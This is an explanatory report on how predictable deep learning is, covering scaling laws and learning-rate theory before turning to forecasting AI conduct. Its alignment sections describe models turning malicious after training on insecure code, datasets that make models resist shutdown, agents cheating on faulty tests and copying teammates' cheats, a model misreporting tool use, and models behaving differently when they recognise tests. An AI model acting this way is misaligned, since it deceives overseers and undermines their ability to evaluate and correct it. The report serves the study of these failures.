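Simon and colleagues show the effect for transformers, the standard design for language models. The best learning rate fell as the models became wider under the usual scaling, while the best η₀ stayed nearly constant under the theoretical scaling, known as μP. Tuning η₀ on a narrow model and reusing it on a wider one is the closest thing in deep learning to testing a small sample of steel and then calculating how a building will behave.

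However, the theory is exact only at infinite width, and it does not fully explain why the transfer works so well at the widths people use. Engineers can use it to set up the large run, but not to predict how good the resulting model will be.

A related rule covers the batch size, the number of examples the computer averages over before each update. For the plain update, doubling both the batch size and the learning rate while halving the number of steps barely changes the course of training. For the adaptive methods that most language models use, theory suggests raising the learning rate in proportion to the square root of the batch size.

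### The edge of stability

Some regularities appeared in experiments before anyone had a theory for them. One concerns curvature. Along the direction in which the loss curves most sharply, it looks roughly like L = ½·λ·x², where λ is the curvature, also called the sharpness. The update then gives

x_new = (1 − η·λ)·x

If the sharpness λ is greater than 2/η, where η is the learning rate, the multiplier is below −1, and x swings from side to side with growing amplitude. For η = 0.02 the threshold is 100. At a sharpness of 90 the multiplier is −0.8, and the swings shrink toward zero. At 110 it is −1.2, and after ten steps the swings are about six times as large.

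In 2021, Cohen and others found that the sharpness usually rises to the threshold, 2/η, and then hovers there, whereas the reasoning above predicts that training will either stay below the threshold or blow up. They trained three kinds of network on small images, using the whole dataset for every update. Later work explained that as the swings grow, they push the weights towards flatter regions, which lowers the sharpness and shrinks the swings again.

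An engineer can therefore predict the sharpness late in training from the learning rate alone. For this kind of training, theorists can also closely predict the path of the parameters. But they can't yet explain quantitatively why the sharpness rises in realistic networks, and the cleanest results don't cover the small random batches that developers use for large models.

### What one example does to another

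*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) studies training on a smaller scale, looking at how one update on one example changes the model's output on another. It splits the effect into three factors: how wrong the model was on the first example, how similarly the network treats the two examples, and a normalising term that arises because probabilities must add up to one.

The analysis helps explain a side effect of training a model against an answer, which Ren calls the squeezing effect. Suppose a model gives three possible answers probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and a developer trains against the third. For simplicity, treat each answer's score as directly adjustable. The update lowers the third score and raises each of the others in proportion to its current probability, so the most likely answer's score rises most. After one step with η = 1, the probabilities are about 71%, 26%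 and 3%, so the second answer has also become less likely, even though the developer didn't train against it.

### Extrapolating the loss

None of these results gives the loss of a large model before anyone has trained it. For that, developers use scaling laws, fitted formulas that relate a model's loss to its size, data or computing power. A common form is

L(C) = E + A·C^(−α)

where C is the amount of computation, counted in arithmetic operations (FLOP). E is the loss that would remain however much computation one added, since nobody can predict text perfectly. All three constants, E, A and α, are fitted.

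Suppose a developer trains three small models and gets the first three losses below. The numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Computation (FLOP) | Loss | Drop from the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 2.60 (measured) | |
| 10^21 | 2.20 (measured) | 0.40 |
| 10^22 | 1.90 (measured) | 0.30 |
| 10^23 | 1.68 (predicted) | 0.23 |
| 10^24 | 1.51 (predicted) | 0.17 |
| 10^25 | 1.38 (predicted) | 0.13 |

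The second drop is three-quarters of the first. If each further drop is three-quarters of the one before, the losses approach a floor of E = 1.00. The other constants are then α ≈ 0.125 and A ≈ 505, and the law predicts a loss of 1.38 for a model trained with a thousand times as much computation as the largest test.

The prediction is sensitive to small measurement errors. If the middle measurement had been 2.21, the forecast would be 1.30 and the floor 0.70; at 2.19, they would be 1.45 and 1.20. Developers can reduce this sensitivity with many more runs over a wider range, but the floor always lies outside the data.

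Scaling laws are used routinely. For example, Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a scaling-based framework for making decisions about pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Yet nobody knows why the loss follows a power law. Researchers have proposed explanations based on the structure of the data, the network and the training method, but according to Simon and colleagues, none can reliably predict the exponent in realistic cases. Simon and colleagues compare scaling laws to Kepler's laws of planetary motion, which astronomers used for decades before Newton explained them.

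### The loss record of 2026

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of pretraining loss. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes that developers use pretraining loss to compare their models and set shared safety standards.

In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) explains that the calculation averages the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct token in a text it had not seen. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists values of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a later model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These correspond to typical probabilities of about 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct token.

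The evaluation organisation METR analysed the record, which covers 13 models tested on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Going from 0.91 to 0.76 would have taken almost seven years at the earlier rate but takes less than one year at the later rate.

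Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown instead. If the computation used for training grows by a steady percentage, the law above gives

rate of fall = α·g·(L − E)

where g is the growth rate of the computation. As L approaches E, the fall slows. For the rate to rise sevenfold while α and E stay the same, g must rise at least sevenfold. If computation had been growing fourfold a year, it would have to start growing about 19,000-fold a year, which no company could manage. So the growth of computation was not steady, or the constants changed, or the measurements mislead.

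The LessWrong user gw, in *gw's Shortform* (2026), thinks OpenAI's own history explains most of the jump. According to gw, OpenAI failed for two years to scale up its pretraining, then released two years of research at once in a model code-named Spud, around March 2026, and followed it with several larger runs. This fits the long flat stretch before 2026. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) points out that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. GPT-4.5, which was larger than its neighbours, had a lower loss, as a scaling law would predict. If gw is right, the ratio of seven reflects an unusually slow period as much as an unusually fast one.

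OpenAI's delays may be only part of the explanation, though. The Chinese outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that the loss also dropped sharply for an internal model that Anthropic trained by November 2026. It also quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who wrote that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP each to train, often far less. Better methods may therefore account for much of Anthropic's progress, but confirming this would require knowing how much compute its earlier models took to train.

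The measurements also have weaknesses. Don't Worry About the Vase reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact, and that OpenAI acknowledges its sample of unseen text is small. The record may also not account for a change in how OpenAI's models divide text into tokens. If a passage has a total loss of 225, its average loss is 0.90 when it is divided into 250 tokens but 1.13 when it is divided into 200 longer ones, although the model predicts the passage equally well. Such a change around the time of GPT-4o could have hidden some earlier progress and so exaggerated the later acceleration.

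Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against computation. A scaling law relates loss to computation, but OpenAI's chart plots it only against dates. The chart is therefore strong evidence against extrapolating loss from dates, but outsiders can't use it to test whether any of OpenAI's scaling laws failed.

### A law for one recipe

A scaling law is specific to a recipe, which is a particular combination of network design, data, training method and settings. Astronomers could rely on Kepler's laws without knowing why they held, because planets don't change how they move. But AI companies change their recipes all the time, and each new recipe can have its own values of E, A and α.

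The old law remains useful for measuring how much a new recipe helps. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes a natural way for a company to do this, which is to use the old recipe's curve to find how much computation that recipe would have needed to match the new model's performance. In the invented example above, a new recipe that reaches a loss of 1.38 with 10^24 FLOP is ten times as efficient as the old one, which needs 10^25.

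Small tests can be misleading about a new recipe because some improvements do little, or even do harm, at small scale and help only in large runs. Davidson illustrates this with made-up figures for "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the network for each token. It might save 10% in a run of 10^20 FLOP but make a run of 10^25 FLOP four times as efficient. A developer who tried it only on small models could easily discard it. The reactor engineers had the same problem when results from small vessels implied the wrong correction for a full-size one.

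A developer who keeps the same training recipe and uses ten times as much computation can reasonably predict the loss from the scaling law. But the law is no basis for predicting the loss of an untried recipe or when someone will find a better one, which were the things that mattered most in 2026.

Nor does the loss determine what the finished model can do. After pretraining, developers train models further with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, and the pretraining loss takes no account of this stage. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's reply to Pachocki, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but sees drawbacks in using it as the basis for a limit. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, picks out GPT-4o and o3, two OpenAI models with nearly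 the same loss and very different capability scores. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, gives more of the figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four and the second-lowest score. Similarly, in the acceleration of 2026, the loss broke its trend but two capability indexes did not, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. Even a perfect forecast of the loss would have left the growth in capabilities uncertain.

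### Will there be a theory?

Simon and colleagues hope that researchers will eventually derive such laws from the update equation, as physicists derive the gas law from the motion of molecules. They call the hoped-for theory "learning mechanics" and list ten open problems they expect it to solve within a decade, including predicting the exponents of scaling laws. They work on such theories themselves, so their optimism is unsurprising, but they also present the arguments against it.

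Sceptics say that competent people have tried for decades and would have found a theory by now if there were one. Simon and colleagues reply that the large networks worth explaining are recent, that far more people from physics and mathematics now work on the problem, and that major sciences usually took at least several decades to develop. The reply is fair, but it gives little reason to expect a theory soon.

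Sceptics also object that theorists understand only toy systems, which are nothing like a language model. Simon and colleagues concede that a theory of a whole language model will take considerable time, but they argue that partial theories already help, for example with learning-rate transfer. They also point to regularities that hold across different designs. For instance, image generators with different designs produce nearly identical pictures when they start from the same random noise. If enough such regularities exist, theorists need not start afresh with every new design. But researchers don't yet know how widely this similarity extends, and for internal representations the answer depends on how they measure it.

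A third group thinks the field really needs a theory of data, since the network only absorbs structure that is already in the data. Simon and colleagues accept that such a theory is necessary, but not that it is sufficient. This is a large concession, because the update equation needs data to produce a gradient and nobody has an equation for the text of the internet.

Others expect AI to explain how deep learning works before people do. In April 2026, Simon and colleagues thought breakthroughs were more likely to come from human scientists working with AI. That is harder to assume now that OpenAI's models produce groundbreaking mathematics. Deep learning also suits automated research better than most sciences, because its experiments run on computers and give clear measurements. Simon and colleagues also argued that people who oversee AI systems will need a theory they can follow themselves,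 which seems a stronger reason for humans to work on theory.

Finally, some say that a model's behaviour is what matters, and that a theory of parameters is too far removed from it. Simon and colleagues largely agree that learning mechanics alone won't answer questions about behaviour. They compare it to studying the physics of a creature alongside its biology and psychology.

### The five questions for training loss

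Pretraining loss does well on most of the five questions from the beginning of this report. Researchers can compute it directly from the model's state by running the model on a sample of text and averaging the loss, whereas they lack a similar way to compute a network's conduct from its parameters.

The update rule for training is exact, more so than any law of physics in a crash simulation. But solving the exact equations doesn't help with forecasting, because for a large model that means training it. Forecasts come instead from a scaling law, which is fitted to earlier runs of the same kind of system and so counts as a fitted part. μP is a partial exception, because theory supplies the exponent and only one constant has to be found by experiment.

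Developers deliberately go beyond the tested range, because the point of a scaling law is to predict a run larger than any before it. In the worked example, the extrapolation covers a factor of a thousand in computation, more than the factor of 400 in volume that misled the engineers who used Crater for the space shuttle. The number and variety of the tests make this tolerable. A developer can train models at many sizes and withhold the largest to see whether the smaller ones predict it, whereas nobody had checked Crater by firing larger pieces of foam at the tiles.

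Developers can also run experiments very close to the real use. They can train a model at a tenth of the planned scale. During the final run, they can compare the loss with the forecast every day, much as weather forecasters check their predictions, and stop the run if the two diverge. If the forecast fails, they lose money and time.

The comparison with weather also shows that a good average can hide rare failures. Weather models trained on data without strong tropical storms still had excellent average scores, and failed only when such a storm arrived. Pretraining loss is likewise an average over a large amount of mostly ordinary text. A model could behave badly in one situation in a million with almost no effect on that average, and its loss curve would still match the forecast.

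## Applying the questions to alignment: what can be predicted about a model's conduct

Developers can forecast a large model's pretraining loss fairly well, but its conduct, such as whether it will ever deceive them, matters more for safety. The property "will not deceive its developers" comes from the same network and the same exact update rule as the loss, but the answers to almost all of the five questions are less favorable for this property than for the loss.

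### Every weight known, and no formula

Anyone who holds a model's weights can run it on a prompt and compute the probability of every possible answer. These probabilities are enough to measure the loss, but two obstacles remain to measuring deception.

One obstacle is the number of prompts. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 different prompts of 100 tokens, and the property has to hold for every prompt the model might receive. Mathematicians often prove statements about infinitely many cases, so the number alone would not rule out a formula. But a proof needs a precise statement, and nobody has one for deception. Suppose a coding model reports that its program passed the tests when the program failed. This may be a lie or a mistake. To tell which, we would have to determine from the network's internal numbers whether the model had registered the failure and whether it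 reported success in order to mislead. No accepted formula extracts those facts. In the notation used for the spring and damper, developers know the state u completely but lack the function Q.

Interpretability, the study of what a network's internal numbers represent, has begun to supply partial measurements. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, compared OpenAI's model GPT-4o before and after further training on bad advice. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the numbers inside one layer as a combination of a few "features" from a dictionary of 2.1 million. Then they took three steps:

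1. Feed the same 44 prompts to the model before and after the training, and keep the 1,000 features whose activity rose most.
2. Add each feature artificially to the original model, and see whether its answers become malicious.
3. Subtract the feature from the misaligned model, and see whether its answers improve.

Of the ten features that stood out, the strongest is most active on text in which morally dubious characters speak, so it was named the "toxic persona". A rise in its activity distinguished the misaligned models from the aligned ones in every case examined. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four other models. Adding a single feature made an aligned model misbehave in up to 62% of its answers.

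The toxic persona feature also gave an early warning. Its activation rose clearly when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while the model still scored 0% misalignment on behavioural tests. Those tests detected misalignment only when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad.

This feature is the closest anyone has come to measuring a model's conduct from its internals, but it is a calibrated indicator, not a formula. Wang and colleagues found it by comparing models they already knew to be misaligned, and they acknowledge that the fault was easy to detect and the extra training was brief. There is some evidence that the feature carries over to other cases, since it also rose in a model that had learned to cheat on coding problems and scored 0% on their main test. Nobody knows whether it would rise in a model that deceives its developers in a polite and helpful tone.

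### The side effect of insecure code

Has anyone established equations for conduct independently of the model being studied? The update rule predicts how parameters change, but it has no variable for honesty. Researchers' knowledge of how training shapes conduct comes from experiments, and the best-known of these surprised the people who ran it.

In early 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues at the nonprofit Truthful AI gave GPT-4o further training on 6,000 examples. In each, a user asked for simple code and the assistant supplied code with a security hole, without mentioning it. The model learned to write insecure code, as expected. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), the model also said that AIs should enslave humans and suggested that a user poison her husband. It gave clearly misaligned answers to a selection of innocent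 questions 20% of the time, and to a larger set 5.9% of the time. The original GPT-4o almost never did. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

The team found this by accident, after the model had rated its own alignment at 40 out of 100. Before publishing, they asked AI safety researchers to rate how surprising various experimental results would be. The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* reports that the respondents rated the actual results as highly surprising. This suggests that nothing in the field's theories had led people to expect them, though finding a result surprising is not quite the same as having predicted it wouldn't happen.

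The controls made the result odder, because neither training on secure code nor training on the same insecure code, when the user had asked for it for teaching purposes, had this effect. Evans offers an explanation in *Emergent Misalignment*, a talk given soon afterwards. A malicious assistant would slip a user bad code much more often than a well-meaning one, so each training step makes the assistant slightly more malicious, and nothing in the data counteracts this. The toxic persona feature fits this account well. But *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) reports misalignment in 5.9% and 4.5% of coherent answers after training on two sets of unusual but harmless tastes, one aesthetic and one scatological. Those rates are about as high as some that other researchers have reported for insecure code, so malice in the data can't be the whole explanation. *Not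 All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) still describes the reason for such broad generalisation as an open question.

GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, showed no misalignment unless the researchers asked it for code, so a developer who had tried the data on it first would probably have seen nothing wrong. Evans found a stronger effect in the newer GPT-4.1.

### Can anyone forecast such side effects now?

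Researchers have since found some regularities. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) compares how strongly a model shows a trait within the training domain and outside it. Plotted against each other on a suitable scale, the two measurements fall along a straight line across several model families. The line is useful, but it is a law fitted to one training recipe. When the researchers trained only the last three layers of the network, the model could learn the task without unsafe behavior spreading beyond the training domain.

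In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal activity on a set of questions before narrow training to try to predict which ones it would answer badly afterward. Their predictions explained 20 to 50% of the variation.

A harder task is to read a training set and predict how it will affect a model's conduct. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, built more than 5,000 such questions from 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of failure, and held back the five most capable models for the final test. When they asked leading AI models directly for a forecast, the answers were close to chance. In their own method, an AI auditor reads the dataset and rates how strongly and how broadly it encourages misconduct. A simple statistical formula then combines those ratings with how often each failure usually appears and how prone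 the model already was to it. Given one case in which the failure appeared and one in which it did not, this method ranks them correctly about 80% of the time, against 50% for guessing.

In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) tested whether people could predict how training data would change a model's behaviour. They used automated search to produce 6,575 small datasets that look ordinary but change a model's behaviour in some unrelated way, such as making it resist being shut down. Twenty-one machine learning researchers read samples of the data and chose the side effect from a list of eight. They were right 63% of the time, while guessing would have been right 50% of the time because many datasets had several side effects. A leading AI model was right 86% of the time.

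Both scores may understate how predictable the effects of ordinary data are, because the search favoured datasets whose effects were hard to predict. In the test, 67% of the datasets made models resist shutdown, so always giving that answer would have beaten the human experts. The AI model often gave that answer, and it named the effect the search had aimed for in only 57% of cases. However, 72% of all the datasets had the same side effect on five other models, so much of the effect comes from the data and could in principle be predicted from it.

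The problem also occurs in practice. Ye and colleagues cite Anthropic's account of a dataset that was meant to teach business skills but made Claude Opus 4.7 less honest. Anthropic discovered the effect only after releasing the model.

### Estimating what is too rare to see

A computer can solve the equations accurately enough for a single answer, because running the model produces the actual answer rather than an approximation. But no one can run the model on every prompt, so testers take a sample, and a sample misses rare events. If a model fails catastrophically in one conversation out of ten million, a test of a million conversations has about a 10% chance of containing at least one failure.

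Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found a way to look further. A prompt that never produced a harmful answer in testing may still have a small chance of doing so, and that chance can be calculated or estimated. They take the ten most dangerous prompts in a small sample and extrapolate to the worst prompt in a larger one. Their fitted law amounts to

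−ln p(n) = A·n^(−b)

where p(n) is the chance that the worst of n prompts produces the harmful answer, and A and b are fitted constants. Suppose −ln p is 10 for the worst of 100 prompts and 7 for the worst of 1,000. (These numbers are invented.) Each tenfold increase then multiplies it by 0.7, which gives 4.9 for 10,000 prompts and 3.4 for 100,000. The chance itself rises from about 1 in 22,000 to 1 in 1,100, then to 1 in 130 and 1 in 31. A tester who saw no failures among the first thousand prompts would have good reason to expect one later.

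Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the risk at 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts about misuse came within a factor of ten. That is crude by engineering standards, but far better than assuming there is no risk because no failures were seen. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) alters the model's internal numbers to make harmful answers more common, counts them, and corrects for the alteration. With 500 samples, this method can estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000.

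Both methods assume that the test prompts resemble the prompts the model will receive in real use. Jones and colleagues draw their test prompts and their "deployment" prompts from the same source. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) reports that such estimates vary substantially with the choice of prompts. The law extrapolates to a larger number of prompts of the same kind, so its estimates may be wrong if real use involves different kinds of prompts.

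### Cheating that spread between agents

Nobody has a list of the conditions that define the tested range for a model's conduct. An experiment in November 2026 found that one of these conditions is what other AI agents are doing, which most tests leave out.

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that every correct program failed. The instructions told agents not to tailor their code to the tests and to report any task they could not complete. An agent counted as cheating if it passed the faulty test, for example by returning the wrong answer that the test expected. In some conditions, agents could open a file with their teammates' earlier code. The figures below are for one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, whose weights never changed.

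| Situation | Agents who cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| Alone, but told that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
| A teammate's cheat in the file, marked as accepted | 94% |
| The same, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat in the file that an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |
| An accepted cheat, plus a warning from an honest teammate | 82% |
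| An unmarked cheat, plus the same warning | 20% |

The jump from 7% to 94% combines two changes, because teams also received the sentence about acceptance. In a cleaner comparison, Vaid varied only the number of accepted cheats in the file. Increasing that number from zero to one raised cheating from 44% to 96% in this model, from 9% to 86% in GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 58% in a third model.

Someone who had tested these agents one at a time would have called them fairly trustworthy. Even someone who knew that imitation mattered would have found the results hard to predict. In networks of 256 agents, cheating on one problem spread from a single planted cheater to 30% of the agents after three more rounds. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites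 another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so even the ranking of models may not carry over between settings.

All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. We therefore can't tell from the results how often such a spread happens in ordinary use. But they show that one line of text in a shared file can matter more than anything measured in tests of a single agent.

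### Model organisms and simulated workplaces

The fifth question is whether there is an experiment close enough to real use to expose a missing phenomenon. Alignment researchers have built several kinds of test rig.

A model organism is an AI model that researchers deliberately train to have a fault so they can study it. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), for instance, uses three, trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice. They gave misaligned answers to 27%, 35% and 27% of unrelated prompts. Such models are cheap to make, and researchers can look inside them and test remedies. Like Semiscale, the small imitation of a reactor, they can reveal an unexpected effect without showing how strong it will be at full scale. Their fault is also put there deliberately, which is a weakness that Semiscale lacked. Wang and colleagues removed almost all the misalignment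 from one of their models with about 120 examples of good code, but a fault that developed over months of training on many tasks might be much harder to find and remove.

Automated audits use one AI system to question another in many invented situations and grade its conduct. They are fast, but their results can conflict with other measures. Chen and colleagues removed suspicious examples from real training data, and the resulting models usually did better on multiple-choice questions about conduct. Tests with Petri, an automated audit that uses open-ended conversations, showed little benefit. If two measures give conflicting results for the same models, at least one is measuring something other than what the developers want to know.

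The test closest to real use comes from OpenAI and is described in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). The test takes real conversations with an older model, removes the last reply, and has the new model answer instead. AI graders count 20 kinds of misconduct in the new replies, then count the same kinds in real use after the release. People can therefore check the forecast, which is rare in alignment. Across three releases, predicted and actual rates agreed well (a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale). When the rate of one kind of misconduct changed by at least half, the simulation predicted the direction of the change in 84% of cases.

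For GPT-5.4, however, the simulation did no better overall than assuming that nothing had changed since the last model. Its one bad miss was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues trace most of the large errors to differences between their simulated environment and the real one. They calculate that with a perfect copy of the environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

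Copying the environment is harder for agents that edit files and use networks, because running an untested model on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. OpenAI therefore built a simulated workplace from about 120,000 coding sessions by its own staff. A second AI model generates the response to each command, with access to the original session, the files as they stood at the time and a database of past responses. When another model had to pick the real session out of a pair, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, about as often as it would by guessing.

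### When the model can recognise the test

A steel sample stretches the same way whether or not anyone is measuring it, but a language model may recognize a test from its wording and behave differently. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 records of its own conversations and asked which were tests. It correctly identified 98.9 to 100% of the conversations from standard tests, including some that OpenAI uses in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. It mistook only 5.4% of real conversations for tests.

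The model could spot a test when asked, and it also thought about being tested without being prompted. In alignment tests, it reasoned explicitly that someone was evaluating it in 1.2 to 26.8% of cases, compared with 0.018% in real use.

A hypothetical model misbehaves at one opportunity in ten, but only when it does not identify the situation as a test. If it recognises 99% of tests, testers will see misconduct in 0.1% of cases. If it mistakes 5% of real use for a test, users will see misconduct in 9.5% of cases, 95 times as often. More tests of the same kind would make the 0.1% estimate more precise, but no closer to the rate in real use. Nobody has shown that GPT-5.2 behaves like this, but a low rate of misconduct on recognisable tests can't rule it out.

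Simulated deployment helps here because its prompts come from real users. On all three of OpenAI's measures, signs that a model recognized a test appeared in simulated deployment at a rate within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real use. Testers still have to write scenarios for dangerous situations that rarely occur in real conversations.

System cards rely heavily on such invented scenes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 includes an assessment of high-stakes misalignment. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that Anthropic underestimated how often the model recognised tests, and that the models grading it came largely from the same family and may share its blind spots. It argues that some conclusions are more confident than the methods allow, but does not claim that the model is unsafe. For a later model, Claude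 Opus 5, Anthropic judged the overall alignment risk to be very low. The reliability of that judgement depends partly on how well the company can correct for test recognition.

### Does safety need a theory first?

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who turned to alignment research in 2021, worked with engineers whose devices had to function the first time, including a sensor for a probe to the sun. In *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, he writes that these engineers knew exactly what the device had to do and under what conditions. Their models predicted the performance of the whole device from the tolerances of its components, and they compared those models with many measurements to find out what they had missed. Byrnes sees nothing comparable for an AI that could found and run a company by itself, because nobody can write down what it should do each day and no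 model predicts its conduct from its parts.

Developers can test each model in use and improve it gradually, trying to keep every step close to the last, but these tests won't show whether the next step is safe if danger begins at a threshold, such as the point at which AI systems could take control and keep it. Byrnes compares this to fearing that a large bomb might ignite the atmosphere and testing a bomb a tenth of the size, then one a fifth of the size. The small tests are safe whether or not the large one is. The analogy works less well for faults that grow steadily. In OpenAI's forecasts, conversations with the previous model were a good guide to the next one. But Williams and colleagues warn that this may fail when a model gains new abilities to act. Vaid's agents also changed their conduct without any change to the model, so putting agents into teams can be a large step even when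 each step in training is small.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a related argument in *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, an online supplement to their book on the danger of superintelligent AI. They argue that a warning sign is of little use without a mature theory of what it means, and that alignment has no such theory. Their example is OceanGate's submersible *Titan*, which had sensors to monitor the strain on its carbon-fibre hull. In July 2022 passengers heard a loud bang, and the readings afterwards showed a permanent change. Nobody at the company treated this as an emergency. After a few more dives, the hull imploded in June 2023 and killed all five people aboard.

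The OceanGate example supports a weaker conclusion than that. The company's director of marine operations warned in 2018 that repeated dives could damage the hull, and the company fired him. A rule to stop diving after any unexplained change would have saved the passengers, and it requires no theory of carbon fibre. In the 1970s, American regulators similarly made worst-case assumptions about the emergency cooling of reactors. AI developers could likewise treat a model as deceptive, and restrict what it can do, until they have evidence that it isn't. With a theory, developers could also know when it is safe to end the restrictions. Without one, caution is expensive and has no obvious stopping point, so companies under commercial pressure will be tempted to explain the warnings away.

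Others stress that researchers can copy an AI, inspect every number inside it and rerun the same situation with one sentence changed, which no reactor engineer could do with a reactor. Vaid's study used 20,111 agents. These abilities make trial and error much faster for any failure that appears in a safe test, but they don't help with a failure that appears only when the model has real power, or only when it is sure that nobody is testing it.

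Copies might also check one another, as a commenter on Byrnes's essay suggests. If each of three copies independently fails one task in a thousand, at least two will fail the same task only about three times in a million. But identical copies have the same weaknesses, and in Vaid's experiments, seeing one another's work made the agents fail together. Developers should therefore not count on three in a million, which is a best case.

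### Proving safety inside a world model

A more ambitious proposal is to prove that an AI system is safe instead of testing it. It needs three things: a world model, which describes mathematically how actions lead to consequences, a precise specification of what counts as harm, and a program that checks a proof. The proof would show that whatever the AI does, the probability of harm in the world model stays below some limit ε. For the real world, this gives

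P(harm) ≤ ε + δ

where δ is the largest error that the world model makes in the probability of any event. If someone proves that ε is one in a million but δ is one in a hundred, the real guarantee is about one in a hundred. The proof supplies ε. Only validation against experiments can supply δ.

The approach is most promising where engineers already have good laws. Chip designers, for example, can prove that a circuit carries out its intended logic, because physics and careful manufacturing make the silicon behave almost exactly like the logical model. Even so, attackers have found that repeatedly reading certain memory cells can flip bits in neighbouring cells, which is impossible in the logical model.

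To support a proof that an AI will not deceive its developers, the world model would have to include the developers and how their beliefs change when they read what the AI writes. No one has laws for that. Supporters reply that AI could help to write and test much better world models, and that some valuable proofs don't involve human minds. For example, one could try to prove that the software around an AI never lets it send data outside a certain network, whatever the AI does. This proof would be about computer code, whose rules are fully known. It would limit the damage a deceptive model can do, but it would not make the model honest.

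## Deciding which alignment research AI can speed up

Nobody has governing equations for a language model's behaviour, so alignment researchers can't calculate how a new model will behave the way engineers calculate how a car will crumple. AI could still speed up their work by supplying labour. An AI agent can read earlier papers, propose a training method, write the code, try it on a real model and analyse the result, and a company can run hundreds of these agents at once. The experiments still have to be run, but people no longer have to run each one themselves.

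Alignment research is more like a clinical trial than a crash simulation. Clinical trials work without a theory of the body, as long as doctors can tell whether patients got better. Likewise, whether AI labour speeds up a piece of alignment research depends on how people check the result.

### Three ways of checking research

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, sorts research into three kinds by how people evaluate it:

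| Kind | How people check it | Examples from alignment |
|---|---|---|
| A number to improve | See whether the score rose | Reducing how often a model flatters users or cheats on tasks |
| Ordinary science | Run experiments, compare with data, test new predictions, sometimes check the mathematics | Showing that training on insecure code makes a model misbehave elsewhere |
| Conceptual argument | Think about it and argue | Deciding which dangers to plan for, defining agency, combining evidence into a case that a model is safe |

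This division depends on whether the work can be checked, not on how much thought it takes. Einstein's theory of relativity was a major conceptual advance, but physicists could test its predictions, so Carlsmith counts it as ordinary science. Research can also become easier to check. For example, worries about models that fake good behaviour were purely conceptual until models became capable enough to experiment on.

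Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating experimental alignment research, because people have a good record of judging ordinary science and experiments on AI models can run at computer speed. People have a much weaker record of judging philosophy and long-range forecasts, where disagreements can last for centuries.

The boundary is less clear-cut than in the table, because every experiment assumes something about what it measures. A test of honesty, for example, may partly measure whether the model recognises tests. A researcher can usually confirm such a flaw if an AI reviewer points it out, but has no comparable way to confirm a reviewer's report that nothing is wrong.

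### Nine agents and one score

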